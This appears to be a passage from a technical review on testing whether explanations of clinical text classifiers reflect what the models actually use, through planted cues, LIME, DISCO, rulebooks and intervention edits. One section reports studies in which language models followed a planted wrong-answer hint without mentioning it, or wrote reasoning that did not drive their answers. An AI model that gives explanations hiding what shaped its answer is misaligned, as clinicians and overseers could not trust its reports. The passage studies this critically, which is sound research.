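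The rule and the model agree on 950 of the 1,000 notes, or 95%, but a rule that never predicts sepsis would agree with the model on 960. The rule flags only 10 of the 40 notes that the model flags, and 20 of the rule's 30 flags are on notes that the model does not flag. Its F1 for the model's sepsis predictions is 2 × 10 / (30 + 40), or 0.29. Macro F1, which Sushil and colleagues used for their sepsis decision lists, is 0.63 here, which is still low enough to cast doubt on the rule.

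The notes that the model gets wrong are especially useful for this check, because a rule that describes the data and a rule that describes the model usually give the same answer when the model agrees with the label. The invented pneumonia model flagged notes naming an antibiotic. Its errors on patients taking antibiotics for acne would show that a rule about antibiotics describes it better than a rule about fever and low oxygen.

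A rule can agree well with the model on flagged notes even if the model doesn't use the words in the rule. Notes that name an antibiotic often mention cultures too, so a rule about cultures could match the output of a model that uses only drug names. Researchers can test whether an explanation method tells such cues apart only if they already know which one the model uses.

### Planted shortcuts

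Bastings and colleagues get that knowledge by planting a shortcut themselves:

1. Invent tokens that appear nowhere in the data, and decide how they will determine the label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set the labels accordingly. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the planted cue. The model trained on the enlarged dataset should be right almost every time, and the other should do no better than chance.
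5. Run the explanation method on the model that learned the cue, and check whether the planted tokens are at the top of its list.

The models trained with the cue were right on at least 99.7% of these texts, compared with 50% for the models trained without it. The first group must therefore have relied on the planted tokens. Average accuracy on the unmodified test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed this reliance.

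The researchers tested three types of cue. With a single token, the label depends on whether the token is present. With a token in context, the token affects the label only if another particular token is also in the text. With an ordered pair, both tokens are present and the label depends on which comes first, much as "fever after surgery" differs from "surgery after fever". For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens alone into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a single token would not be enough to predict the label.

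The table shows results for the longest texts, film reviews of about 200 words. Each figure is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. For single-token cues, this counts only the top-ranked token, and for the other cues it counts the top two.

| Method | BERT: single / in context / ordered | LSTM: single / in context / ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
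| Gradient × input | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 |

Gradient length ignores the direction of a word's gradient and measures only its size. Integrated gradients average the gradient over a series of steps from a blank text to the real one. (The figures here use a mask token as the blank for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. Other choices gave different results.)

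Sushil and colleagues built their sepsis decision lists from gradient × input scores. These scores found every single-token cue in LSTMs, the kind of network they used, but in BERT their precision did not exceed 0.59 on any dataset. An auditor who applied the same method to BERT could therefore build rules from the wrong words. Gradient length works much better for BERT, but it has no sign, so it can't show whether a phrase raises or lowers the sepsis score, which a rule needs to specify.

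A method that passes with a single token may fail with a pair. A precision of 0.50 can mean that the method ranks one token high and the other low. An auditor would then see "surgery" near the top of the list but miss that the order of the tokens mattered.

Planted tokens are easier to find than real cues because they determine the label perfectly and resemble no other word. A real cue such as "rehab bed confirmed" is an imperfect sign of discharge and overlaps with signs of actual recovery. Each result also comes from a single training run. Failing the test is a good reason to drop a method, but passing it is not enough to show that the method finds real cues.

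Many tests of explanations depend on altered texts, which later work has examined more closely. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tests explanations of Gemma-2b, a model that generates text, using altered inputs designed to stay within the kind of text the model normally reads. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, as part of its definition of faithfulness, that importance scores predict the effect of changing the input and that the changed inputs be of a kind the model was trained on.

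In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP scores for internal features of GPT-2 Small with the effects of switching those features off or turning them up. They found that a method can predict the direction of a feature's effect well without ranking features correctly by importance. They also warn that checking whether two explanation methods agree cannot replace an intervention.

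### LIME on discharge summaries

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many copies of a note with random words hidden, records the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a linear formula that estimates the prediction based on which words remain. A word's importance is its weight in that formula.

*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* applies LIME to a ModernBERT classifier fine-tuned on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The dataset has 467 summaries of patients with kidney stones, each labeled by whether the stay was longer than the median. Discharge summaries are written too late to forecast the length of a stay, so the classifier is only a test case for explanations.

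In the first demonstration, the researchers deleted LIME's ten top-ranked words one by one from each of 20 test notes. Deleting the top one or two usually caused a sharp drop in the model's confidence. After three or four, further deletions made little difference. Deleting random words lowered confidence more gradually. LIME had evidently identified a few words that mattered, but an auditor who wrote rules from all ten would mostly be using words that had little effect.

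The next demonstration pooled the top ten words from each of 20 summaries. The most frequent included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After the researchers filtered out such items, the list contained "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral". The paper treats the unfiltered list as a weakness of LIME, but the model may have used those tokens. In MIMIC-IV, underscores mark places where software removed names and dates, and summaries of longer stays probably contain more of them. Filtering makes the list look more medical without making it more faithful to the model, and it removes the formatting cues that someone checking for shortcuts is looking for.

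For the last demonstration, the researchers wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 versions with words missing. The classifier predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75 for 86 of them (17.2%). One version, which scored 0.778, had lost most of its grammar and included the fragment "Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin." LIME fits its formula to predictions like these, although the classifier never trained on such broken text.

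The 17.2% is hard to interpret, though, because the paper doesn't give the prediction for the intact note, so readers can't tell how much the missing words changed the prediction. The intact note, a few lines about a heart problem, was also unlike the long summaries about kidney stones that the model was trained on.

Without knowing how much each word contributes to the model's prediction, nobody can tell whether the underscores came from LIME or from the model. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression on simulated admission notes from MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. Its weights show exactly how much each word contributes, so they could check LIME and SHAP against them. For one patient, LIME's list of top words shared only two entries with the true list,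 "intubated" and the word stem "unrespons". SHAP's list had only one wrong entry. A single patient is weak evidence, but SHAP also did better than LIME on an additive model.

Naylor and colleagues then tested two scores meant to measure the quality of an explanation. One, called infidelity, measures the error in an explanation's predictions of how the output changes when random noise is added to the input, so lower is better. The logistic regression's true explanation scored 0.00192, between SHAP at 0.00184 and LIME at 0.00195. For the additive model, the true explanation scored worst of all. The true explanations also scored as less stable than those from SHAP or LIME when the researchers replaced a few words with similar ones. A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the model, because the true explanation can score worse than an approximation.

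### DISCO and its human ratings

A list of important words still leaves the auditor to guess the rule. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, search directly for phrases that cause a prediction. Their method starts with phrases that occur often in the training texts and keeps those that go with one of the model's predictions. It measures this with normalized pointwise mutual information:

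NPMI = log[P(y | s) / P(y)] / −log P(s, y)

Here *s* is the phrase and *y* is the prediction. NPMI is 1 if they always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together. Suppose 10% of notes contain "sepsis pathway", and the model flags all of those notes and 20% of notes overall. NPMI is then log(1 / 0.2) / −log(0.1), or 0.70.

The phrase could still merely occur alongside whatever the model uses. To check this, DISCO inserts the phrase into other texts for which the model's prediction is close to 50:50. DISCO accepts the phrase as a rule if the average probability of the expected label across these texts is above 0.7. On a dataset of short film reviews, 17 of 67 candidates passed, compared with 127 of 130 on a reading-comprehension dataset.

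Zhang and colleagues also planted phrases such as "ten nine eight seven". When the phrases were common and strongly associated with one label, DISCO found them in three of the four datasets. It missed some in the film reviews, which were short.

Inserting phrases produces broken text such as "generic slasher - movie nonsense , this film s not without style", a problem DISCO shares with LIME. DISCO is also limited by starting from undecided texts, because a phrase that changes the prediction there may hardly matter in a long note with plenty of other evidence.

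Agreement with LIME, which Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence that DISCO's rules are faithful, evidently could not show which phrases affected the predictions. On long film reviews, phrases that had passed only the association test agreed with LIME slightly better than phrases that had also passed the causal check (0.923 against 0.913).

Four machine-learning developers then judged whether each rule was a "wrong reason", meaning incomprehensible or implausible for the task. Zhang and colleagues measured the developers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The developers agreed completely on the reading-comprehension rules. On the rules from an LSTM trained on short film reviews, kappa was −0.041, slightly worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to very short rules, such as one that predicts a negative review from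 "n't". People could easily disagree about that rule because negation is common in complaints but also appears in praise such as "you won't regret it".

None of these texts were clinical, and none of the raters were doctors. Doctors might not agree any better, because a medical cue can have a reasonable explanation and still be dangerous to use, as the asthma rule was. Ratings like these measure how plausible a rule looks, so they can't make up for poor evidence that the model follows it.

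### EXTC and its rulebook

Language models can generate explanations for their predictions in full sentences, which are easier to read than importance scores. However, these explanations are also model output and may not reflect how the model made the prediction.

EXTC, the rulebook system in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, also writes an explanation for each case. A prompted model, gpt-4.1-mini, first classifies training texts using a rulebook that starts empty. Another model adds an exception when a rule leads to a mistake and drafts a new rule when none covers a case. A search then keeps the set of at most eight rules that performs best on validation texts.

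After training on 180 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, the system arrived at four rules for predicting readmission. One, which a doctor could easily accept, predicts readmission if a patient goes home after major surgery with an unresolved complication, such as still being unable to urinate without a catheter.

Next, gpt-4.1-mini used the rulebook to write explanations for the full training set, and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, learned to imitate those that ended in the correct label. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the smaller model for correct predictions. The researchers tested each stage on 1,000 summaries, 22% of which were followed by a readmission. A separate language model rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

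| Classifier | Macro F1 | Explanation rating |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini without rules | 0.517 | 3.58 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with the rulebook | 0.597 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on the explanations | 0.620 | 4.29 |
| The same after reinforcement learning (EXTC) | 0.652 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on labels only | 0.630 | 3.36 |

EXTC has the best scores, although 0.652 is still modest. The ratings are not evidence of fidelity, because the rater compared each explanation with a list of the patient's risk factors. An explanation can cite real risk factors that had no influence on the prediction. (The explanation for the model trained on labels consisted of text fragments with high importance scores, which would read badly even if they were accurate.)

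The final model no longer sees the rulebook when it classifies a summary. The paper compares its predictions with those of gpt-4.1-mini using the rulebook, finds that they agree on 87.1% of summaries, and concludes that the rulebook describes most of the final model's decisions. It doesn't give the agreement separately for readmissions, but the published F1 scores, balanced accuracies and changes in errors are enough to estimate it. Per 1,000 summaries, the result is roughly:

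| | EXTC predicts readmission | EXTC predicts none |
|---|---|---|
| Rulebook predicts readmission | 115 | 75 |
| Rulebook predicts none | 55 | 755 |

Two classifiers that flagged as many patients as EXTC and the rulebook do, but at random, would agree on about 70% of summaries. On the readmission predictions, the F1 between EXTC and the rulebook is about 0.64. When EXTC predicts a readmission, the rulebook also predicts one only about two times in three, so someone who had read the four rules would often be surprised by the patients EXTC flags.

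EXTC corrected the rulebook classifier's errors on 8.7% of summaries and introduced new errors on 4.2%. But it gained that accuracy by departing from the rules, so the rulebook describes it less faithfully. Even where the two agree, EXTC may have relied on different words in the summary.

### Reasoning chains from medical guidelines

Guidelines with fixed arithmetic allow a stricter test, because a program can check every step. Staniek and colleagues trained models to write out the calculations for SOFA, the Sepsis-3 label and SAPS-II (Simplified Acute Physiology Score) from MIMIC-III measurements. SAPS-II adds up points for 12 changing measurements, age, type of admission and chronic disease, then converts the total into a probability of death in hospital.

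Staniek and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 15,000 worked examples. The prompted models received the rules and one worked example. The researchers checked whether each step in a reasoning chain followed from the steps before it and whether its value matched the patient's record. For sepsis, the models also had to forecast the next 24 hours of measurements.

| | Fine-tuned Llama 8B | Prompted Llama 70B | Prompted Qwen 27B |
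|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS-II total follows from earlier steps | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SOFA total, first day, follows from earlier steps | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| SOFA total, first day, matches record | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| SOFA total, next day, matches record | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| F1 for sepsis | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The fine-tuned model also handled exceptions for certain chronic illnesses and treatments almost perfectly, but its advantage in the SOFA totals disappeared when it had to forecast the next day. Connecting it to a dedicated forecasting network raised the F1 for sepsis to 0.31. Since 7.3% of cases were positive, never predicting sepsis would have been 92.7% accurate, which is higher than any of the models.

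The comparison shows the value of 15,000 examples rather than a limit of prompting. Staniek and colleagues also had to leave out commercial models because of the dataset's privacy rules.

They caution that a correct chain does not prove that the model computed its prediction that way. Their own results support this, since a version of the combined model trained to output only the answer predicted nearly as well, with an F1 of 0.28.

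In another test, the models received a correct chain up to the last measurement and completed it. The share of valid sepsis conclusions fell from 0.97 to 0.68 for Qwen and stayed at 1.00 for the fine-tuned model. A chain can be valid for trivial reasons, for example when a model predicts the same wrong SOFA score for both days and correctly concludes from those scores that nothing has changed. Starting from a correct chain rules out some of these cases.

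The fine-tuned model can evidently continue a correct calculation. A further test would put a wrong creatinine value into the chain and check whether the kidney score and the sepsis conclusion change. If they don't, the model must be getting its answer from something other than that value.

### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

Several groups ran tests of this kind in 2026, though mostly on medical exam questions rather than patients' notes. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, mostly open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They shortened the written reasoning, deleted steps or replaced decisive words, and had each model continue from the altered version. Accuracy typically did not change. The models were also just as accurate without writing out any reasoning.

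This suggests that the models did not need the written reasoning for these questions. But the question was still in the prompt, so a model could have ignored the damaged reasoning and solved the problem again.

Xu and colleagues also edited the questions. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. For 72.9% of edits to severity, negation, age or sex, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

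That figure probably overstates the problem. Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually right. A model can also be right to leave out an irrelevant change of age. The mountain sickness example is stronger evidence because the reasoning restates a fact that is no longer in the question. The figure is also a poor way to rank models, because Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but also the lowest accuracy, 24%.

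*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested three models that newer ones have since replaced (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 exam questions. For each step in a model's reasoning, the researchers blanked out the corresponding content in the question and asked the model again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing.

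They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares two rates with very different denominators. ChatGPT-5, for example, initially got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, so even correcting most of the 8 would change few answers. Average accuracy fell by one to five percentage points across the three models, so the removals did more harm than good overall.

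Their test with hints is more convincing because it works like a planted shortcut. They added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, although all three had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly without hints. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Similarly, a model might repeat a diagnosis already written in a clinical note and then explain its prediction by citing the patient's fever and blood pressure.

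Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's stated reasons led to its answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) finds, on 150 exam questions, that the stated reasons often had less causal influence on correct answers than on incorrect ones. Redundant clues might explain part of this, since a model can still answer an easy question correctly after losing any one of them. The paper also warns that consistent answers, or agreement between several models, can hide reasoning made up after the fact.

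The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compares a model's written reasoning with its internal representations. The evidence so far comes from changing a model's inputs and observing its outputs.

### Checks before asking a doctor

An auditor should put a rule through these checks before asking whether it makes medical sense:

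- Someone who has only the note can apply the rule, without importance scores or any other output from the model.
- On new notes, the rule finds most of the cases the model flags, and the model flags most of the cases the rule finds. The auditor should report the full table of counts and compare the rule with one that never predicts the outcome.
- The rule also predicts the model's mistakes. If it matches the labels better than the model's output on those notes, it describes the data.
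- The extraction method finds a planted cue of the same form, in the same kind of model and in notes of similar length. For a rule about a phrase, that means planting a phrase instead of a single word. The method should not report the cue for a model trained without it.
- The rule turns up again when the auditor repeats the extraction with a different random seed. LIME, for instance, can give different words on each run.
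- Deleting the words in the rule changes the model's predictions more than deleting random words from the same notes.
- If the rule comes from the model's own explanation, altering a step in the reasoning changes the answer accordingly, and the explanation mentions a planted hint when the model follows it.

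## Changing the suspected cue while the illness stays the same

Notes that mention sepsis tend to describe very sick patients. If a classifier gives these notes high scores, it may be responding to the word itself or to the fever and low blood pressure also recorded in the notes. An intervention test can separate these explanations by changing the cue in a note, leaving the clinical facts alone, and measuring how the prediction changes. Counting how often a rule agrees with the model cannot separate them.

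### Running an intervention test

The test has five steps:

1. Write the cue as a condition that a program can check. "Mentions sepsis" is too vague. A search for the letters also finds "asepsis", which means keeping a wound free of germs, while a search for the whole word misses "urosepsis" and "septic".
2. Find notes where the cue and the truth disagree, such as notes that contain the word but belong to patients without sepsis. A model that relies on the word should get many of these wrong.
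3. Edit the cue. The auditor can delete it, insert it into notes that lack it, or swap it for something comparable, so that "mother died of sepsis" becomes "mother died of a stroke".
4. Confirm that the clinical facts are the same. A reader who has not seen the original should reach the same conclusion about the patient from the edited note.
5. Run the model on both versions of each note and subtract one prediction from the other.

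The fourth step is the hardest. Suppose a note about a patient without sepsis contains the lines "Fever on day 2. Sepsis ruled out, cultures negative."

| Edit | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "Fever on day 2. Ruled out, cultures negative." | The sentence is broken |
| Delete the sentence | "Fever on day 2." | Without the negative cultures, an infection looks more likely |
| Use a synonym | "Fever on day 2. Septicaemia ruled out, cultures negative." | The model may treat both words alike |
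| Keep only the findings | "Fever on day 2. Cultures negative." | The doctor's conclusion is gone |

The last edit is usually the best of the four, but it removes some information. Whether this loss matters depends on whether the task allows the model to use a doctor's conclusion.

### Comparing the edit with a harmless one

A changed prediction does not prove that the cue mattered, because language models often change their answers after harmless rewording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence per case, it changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. With paraphrases as the comparison, only 5 of 120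 tests were significant, and about six would be expected by chance if each test had a 5% false-positive rate.

The models could still be biased, because two kinds of edit can change the same number of answers even if only one shifts the answers in a consistent direction. The same method found a clear shift of this kind when models predicted people's occupations from short biographies.

To make the comparison fair, Yang, Levy and colleagues measure what share of the tokens the targeted edit changes and have a language model paraphrase the original by about the same amount. In a test of a cue, the paraphrase should leave the cue in place. Here are invented sepsis probabilities for five notes:

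| Note | Original | Cue removed | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Removing the cue lowers the average by 15 points and the harmless edit lowers it by 2, so about 13 points are due to the cue. A paired t-test divides this change by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the five differences divided by the square root of the number of notes. The standard deviation is 14.5 points, so the standard error is 14.5 / √5 = 6.5 and t is −13 / 6.5 = −2. Chance could easily produce a t of −2 with five notes. With the same average and standard deviation in 50 notes, t would be about −6, which chance would be very unlikely to produce.

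The probabilities are more informative than the yes-or-no answers. For note 2, the harmless edit raises the probability by only 3 points, but this crosses the 0.5 threshold and changes the answer. Removing the cue lowers the probability by 13 points without changing the answer.

### UNMASK

The fullest version of the procedure also searches for the cues. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a system that works as follows:

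1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A model from another company, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description.
2. A statistical screen keeps patterns that go with a label more often than chance would explain, with a correction for the number of patterns tested. The association has to hold again in the 30% of texts that the first test did not use. The screen drops a pattern if it occurs in more than 90% of the texts with the label, since it may be part of the label's definition, or if fewer than 35% of the texts containing it have the label.
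3. The system then looks at the counter-evidence group, meaning texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the model predicts the associated label more often for these texts than for texts without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the next step.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. Its instructions rule out near-synonyms. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
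5. A paired t-test compares the model's predictions before and after the edit. The pattern counts as a cue the model uses if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on general text, not clinical notes. Their main dataset consists of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the screen, including negation in the second sentence, which often accompanies a contradiction. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more pretraining, relied on only six, so a model does not always use a shortcut that is present in the data.

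The pattern that failed for both models pairs a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest link to its label, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong association does not guarantee that a model uses the pattern. But removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some patterns that passed, and the test used only 27 text pairs. The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are better evidence. For one negation pattern with 78 pairs, the same edits clearly lowered BERT's predictions and had practically no effect on RoBERTa's.

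This test measures whether a model uses a cue, but a person still has to decide whether it should, because a model can also rely on a cue that isn't a shortcut. In a dataset of toxic online comments, insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect of all the patterns, and insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic. For film reviews, the system found no reliance on words such as "terrible". Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words are what the task is about, but the same reasoning would apply to insults in toxic comments. A more likely explanation is that a review that has to stay negative must contain other negative wording.

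A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. For sentence pairs, 45 of 50 had. In the five doubtful pairs, the edit slightly changed the meaning, for example by replacing "never" with "rarely". Such changes matter more in a clinical note, because "no chest pain" and "little chest pain" can lead to different diagnoses.

### Testing "mentions sepsis"

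The sepsis classifier for discharge notes is well suited to this procedure. Of the 58,028 notes that Sushil and colleagues used, about 52,200 have no sepsis code. About 6,800 of those still contain the word "sepsis", and these form the counter-evidence group.

The cue would pass the statistical screen. The odds of a mention are 70 to 30 (2.33) among septic notes and 13 to 87 (0.15) among the others, so the odds ratio is about 16, far above the minimum of 1.5. The word occurs in 70% of septic notes, below the 90% ceiling.

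The word only just passes the last filter, because about 37% of the notes containing it are labelled septic and the floor is 35%. Ravuru and Srivastava set that floor for samples with equal numbers of each label. If a disease appears in one note in ten, the floor would discard a cue that triples the risk from 10% to 30%. An auditor should either lower the floor or draw a balanced sample, in which about 84% of the notes with the word would be septic.

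Next, the auditor compares how often the classifier flags the 6,800 non-septic notes with the word and the roughly 45,400 without it. Suppose it flags 20% of the first group and 3% of the second. This gap suggests that the classifier relies on the word but does not prove it. Doctors mention sepsis when a patient looks ill, so the 6,800 patients were probably sicker than the rest. Some of them may have had sepsis that the coders missed, in which case the flags were correct. A doctor should read a sample of the charts before anyone treats the flags as errors.

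If removing every mention of the word lowers the share from 20% to 5%, the word accounts for most of the difference. If the share stays near 20%, the classifier is responding to something else in those notes, which could be signs of illness or another cue, such as the name of an antibiotic.

Unlike UNMASK, this plan edits the counter-evidence group, which here means non-septic notes that mention sepsis. UNMASK uses that group only for screening and edits texts that have the associated label, here the septic notes. Some septic notes may contain no evidence of sepsis apart from the stated diagnosis, so deleting the word from them would change the clinical facts. Removing a misleading mention from a non-septic note should only make the correct answer easier to reach.

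Length is another difficulty. Ravuru and Srivastava's sentence-pair models take at most 128 tokens, whereas a discharge summary can be thousands of tokens long. A language model that rewrites a whole summary may also change a dose or a blood pressure. It is safer to use the model only to rewrite the sentences that contain the cue and have a program copy the rest.

The same method can show whether the heading in the extracted rule "sepsis major surgical" affects the network's predictions. The auditor would replace "Major Surgical or Invasive Procedure" with "Operations", leave "sepsis" in place and check whether the predictions change.

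### Drug use inferred from alcohol and smoking

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* applies an intervention to real clinical text. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues used social history sections from MIMIC-III, which record habits such as smoking and drinking. Annotators had already marked whether each patient used drugs currently, in the past or not at all. The models had to find any mention of drugs and then choose the patient's status.

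The main measure is the false-positive rate, the share of patients without recorded drug use whom the model reports as current or past users. For Llama-3.1-70B prompted without examples, the rate was 66.2% for patients who drank alcohol currently or in the past and 28.8% for the others. The published rates correspond to 96 of 145 notes and 64 of 222.

The 37.4-point gap shows only a correlation. To test whether mentions of alcohol caused it, the researchers deleted them and ran the model again. The rate in the first group fell 11.0 points to 55.2%, which closes about 30% of the gap (11.0 / 37.4).

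Even 30% overstates how much the gap narrowed. Notes about patients who don't drink also mention alcohol, usually to deny it, and deleting those mentions lowered their rate from 28.8% to 25.2%. With both groups' notes edited, the gap is 29.9 points, only 20% smaller than before the edits.

Smoking is an obvious candidate for the rest. The published rates are precise enough to work out how many notes fall into each combination of habits:

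| Patients without recorded drug use | False positives, original notes | After deleting alcohol mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither alcohol nor smoking | 28 of 146 (19%) | 23 of 146 (16%) |
| Smoking only | 36 of 76 (47%) | 33 of 76 (43%) |
| Alcohol only | 33 of 59 (56%) | 24 of 59 (41%) |
| Both | 63 of 86 (73%) | 56 of 86 (65%) |

Smoking is more common among the drinkers (86 of 145) than among the non-drinkers (76 of 222). If the non-drinkers had the same share of smokers as the drinkers, the rate for non-drinkers would be about 36% instead of 29%, so smoking explains roughly 7 of the 37 points. It cannot explain the third row, where the patients don't smoke and the model still reports drug use for 41% of them after the alcohol mentions are removed.

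The deletion itself may be part of the problem. The paper illustrates the task with an invented note, "Patient occasionally uses alcohol. Denies any illicit drug use," in which the annotated alcohol mention is the single word "alcohol". If the researchers removed only such words, the first sentence became "Patient occasionally uses", which sounds more like drug use than the original. Consistent with this explanation, deleting alcohol mentions raised the false-positive rate for non-drinkers from 11.7% to 16.2% when the same model had three solved examples in its prompt. Replacing "alcohol" with "coffee" would keep the sentence complete.

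Drinkers' notes may also contain other cues that the model associates with drugs, such as homelessness or imprisonment. The remaining gap could come from these cues, from damaged sentences, or from notes that are hard to interpret. The experiment shows that alcohol mentions contribute to the errors, but not that they cause most of them.

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* also reports that Llama-3.1-70B wrongly inferred drug use for 71% of male drinkers and 54% of female drinkers. Among patients who did not drink, the rates for men and women were almost equal. The paper calls the gender difference another spurious correlation, but nobody swapped the patients' gender in the notes, so the men's notes may have differed in other ways. Only 41 of the drinkers were women.

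### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to reduce the errors by putting three or about eight solved examples in the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or adding a warning not to infer one habit from another. They also fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on the MIMIC notes. The table shows the false-positive rates on the original notes.

| Model and method | Drinkers | Others | Gap in points |
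|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, no examples | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37 |
| Llama 70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 37 |
| Llama 70B, more examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 35 |
| Llama 70B, warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35 |
| Llama 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27 |
| Llama 8B, no fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 36 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20 |

Every method lowered the error rates, but examples and warnings hardly changed the gap. They seem mainly to have made the model report drug use less often for everyone. With the warning, the model was still more than seven times as likely to falsely report drug use for a drinker as for another patient. Step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning narrowed the gap but didn't remove it.

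The paper gives no figures for missed drug users. A model that always answers "none" has a false-positive rate of zero, so some of the improvement may have come from answering "none" more often, including for patients who do use drugs. An auditor should report both false positives and missed cases.

A model can also have a high error rate without using a shortcut. Qwen-72B, given three examples, wrongly reported drug use for 53% of smokers and 53% of non-smokers, so smoking apparently had little to do with its errors. Llama3-Med42-70B, a medically trained model, had the largest gap, wrongly reporting drug use for 66.9% of drinkers and 16.2% of others. Deleting mentions of alcohol lowered the rate for drinkers to 53.1% and left the rate for others unchanged.

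### Changing age, gender and ethnicity

Patient traits are easy to edit because doctors describe them in a few standard phrases. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2022), an early study of this kind, changed the age, gender or ethnicity in 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III. It compared three BERT models that predict in-hospital death and discharge diagnoses and differ only in their pretraining. Their AUROCs for death ranged from 0.826 to 0.843.

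Despite these similar scores, the models differed greatly in how age affected their predictions. When the researchers varied the age from 18 to 89, BioBERT's average predicted risk of death hardly changed. CORe's predictions closely followed the age pattern in the training data, including its random bumps. PubMedBERT predicted a slightly higher risk from age 60 onward.

The results also show that a change in the prediction can be medically justified. Old age does raise the risk of death, so it is a weakness that BioBERT's predictions stay stable when the patient's age changes. BioBERT also predicted fewer urinary tract disorders when the patient was male, which is reasonable given the anatomy. Other changes are harder to justify. CORe and BioBERT predicted many diagnoses less often when a note described the patient as African American, which could lead doctors to order fewer tests. All three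 models predicted a slightly lower risk of death for transgender patients, and the training data contained only seven such patients. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that the results do not divide neatly into correct and false behaviour, and that medical professionals should decide which traits count as risk factors.

In their tests, mentioning any ethnicity lowered the predicted risk of death in all three models. For PubMedBERT, it fell from 0.333 to between 0.329 and 0.331 for each of the four ethnicities. Since the direction was always the same, the models may have been reacting to an extra word and not to ethnicity. Comparing these results with the effect of adding a neutral word, such as "pleasant", to the description of the patient would have tested this.

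Before changing a trait, the auditor should ask a doctor whether the prediction should change and in which direction. For pneumonia mortality, a higher age should raise the predicted risk, and a different first name should not affect it. Gender-swap tests should exclude conditions that only one sex can have, because the swapped patient could not exist.

### Tests on hosted models

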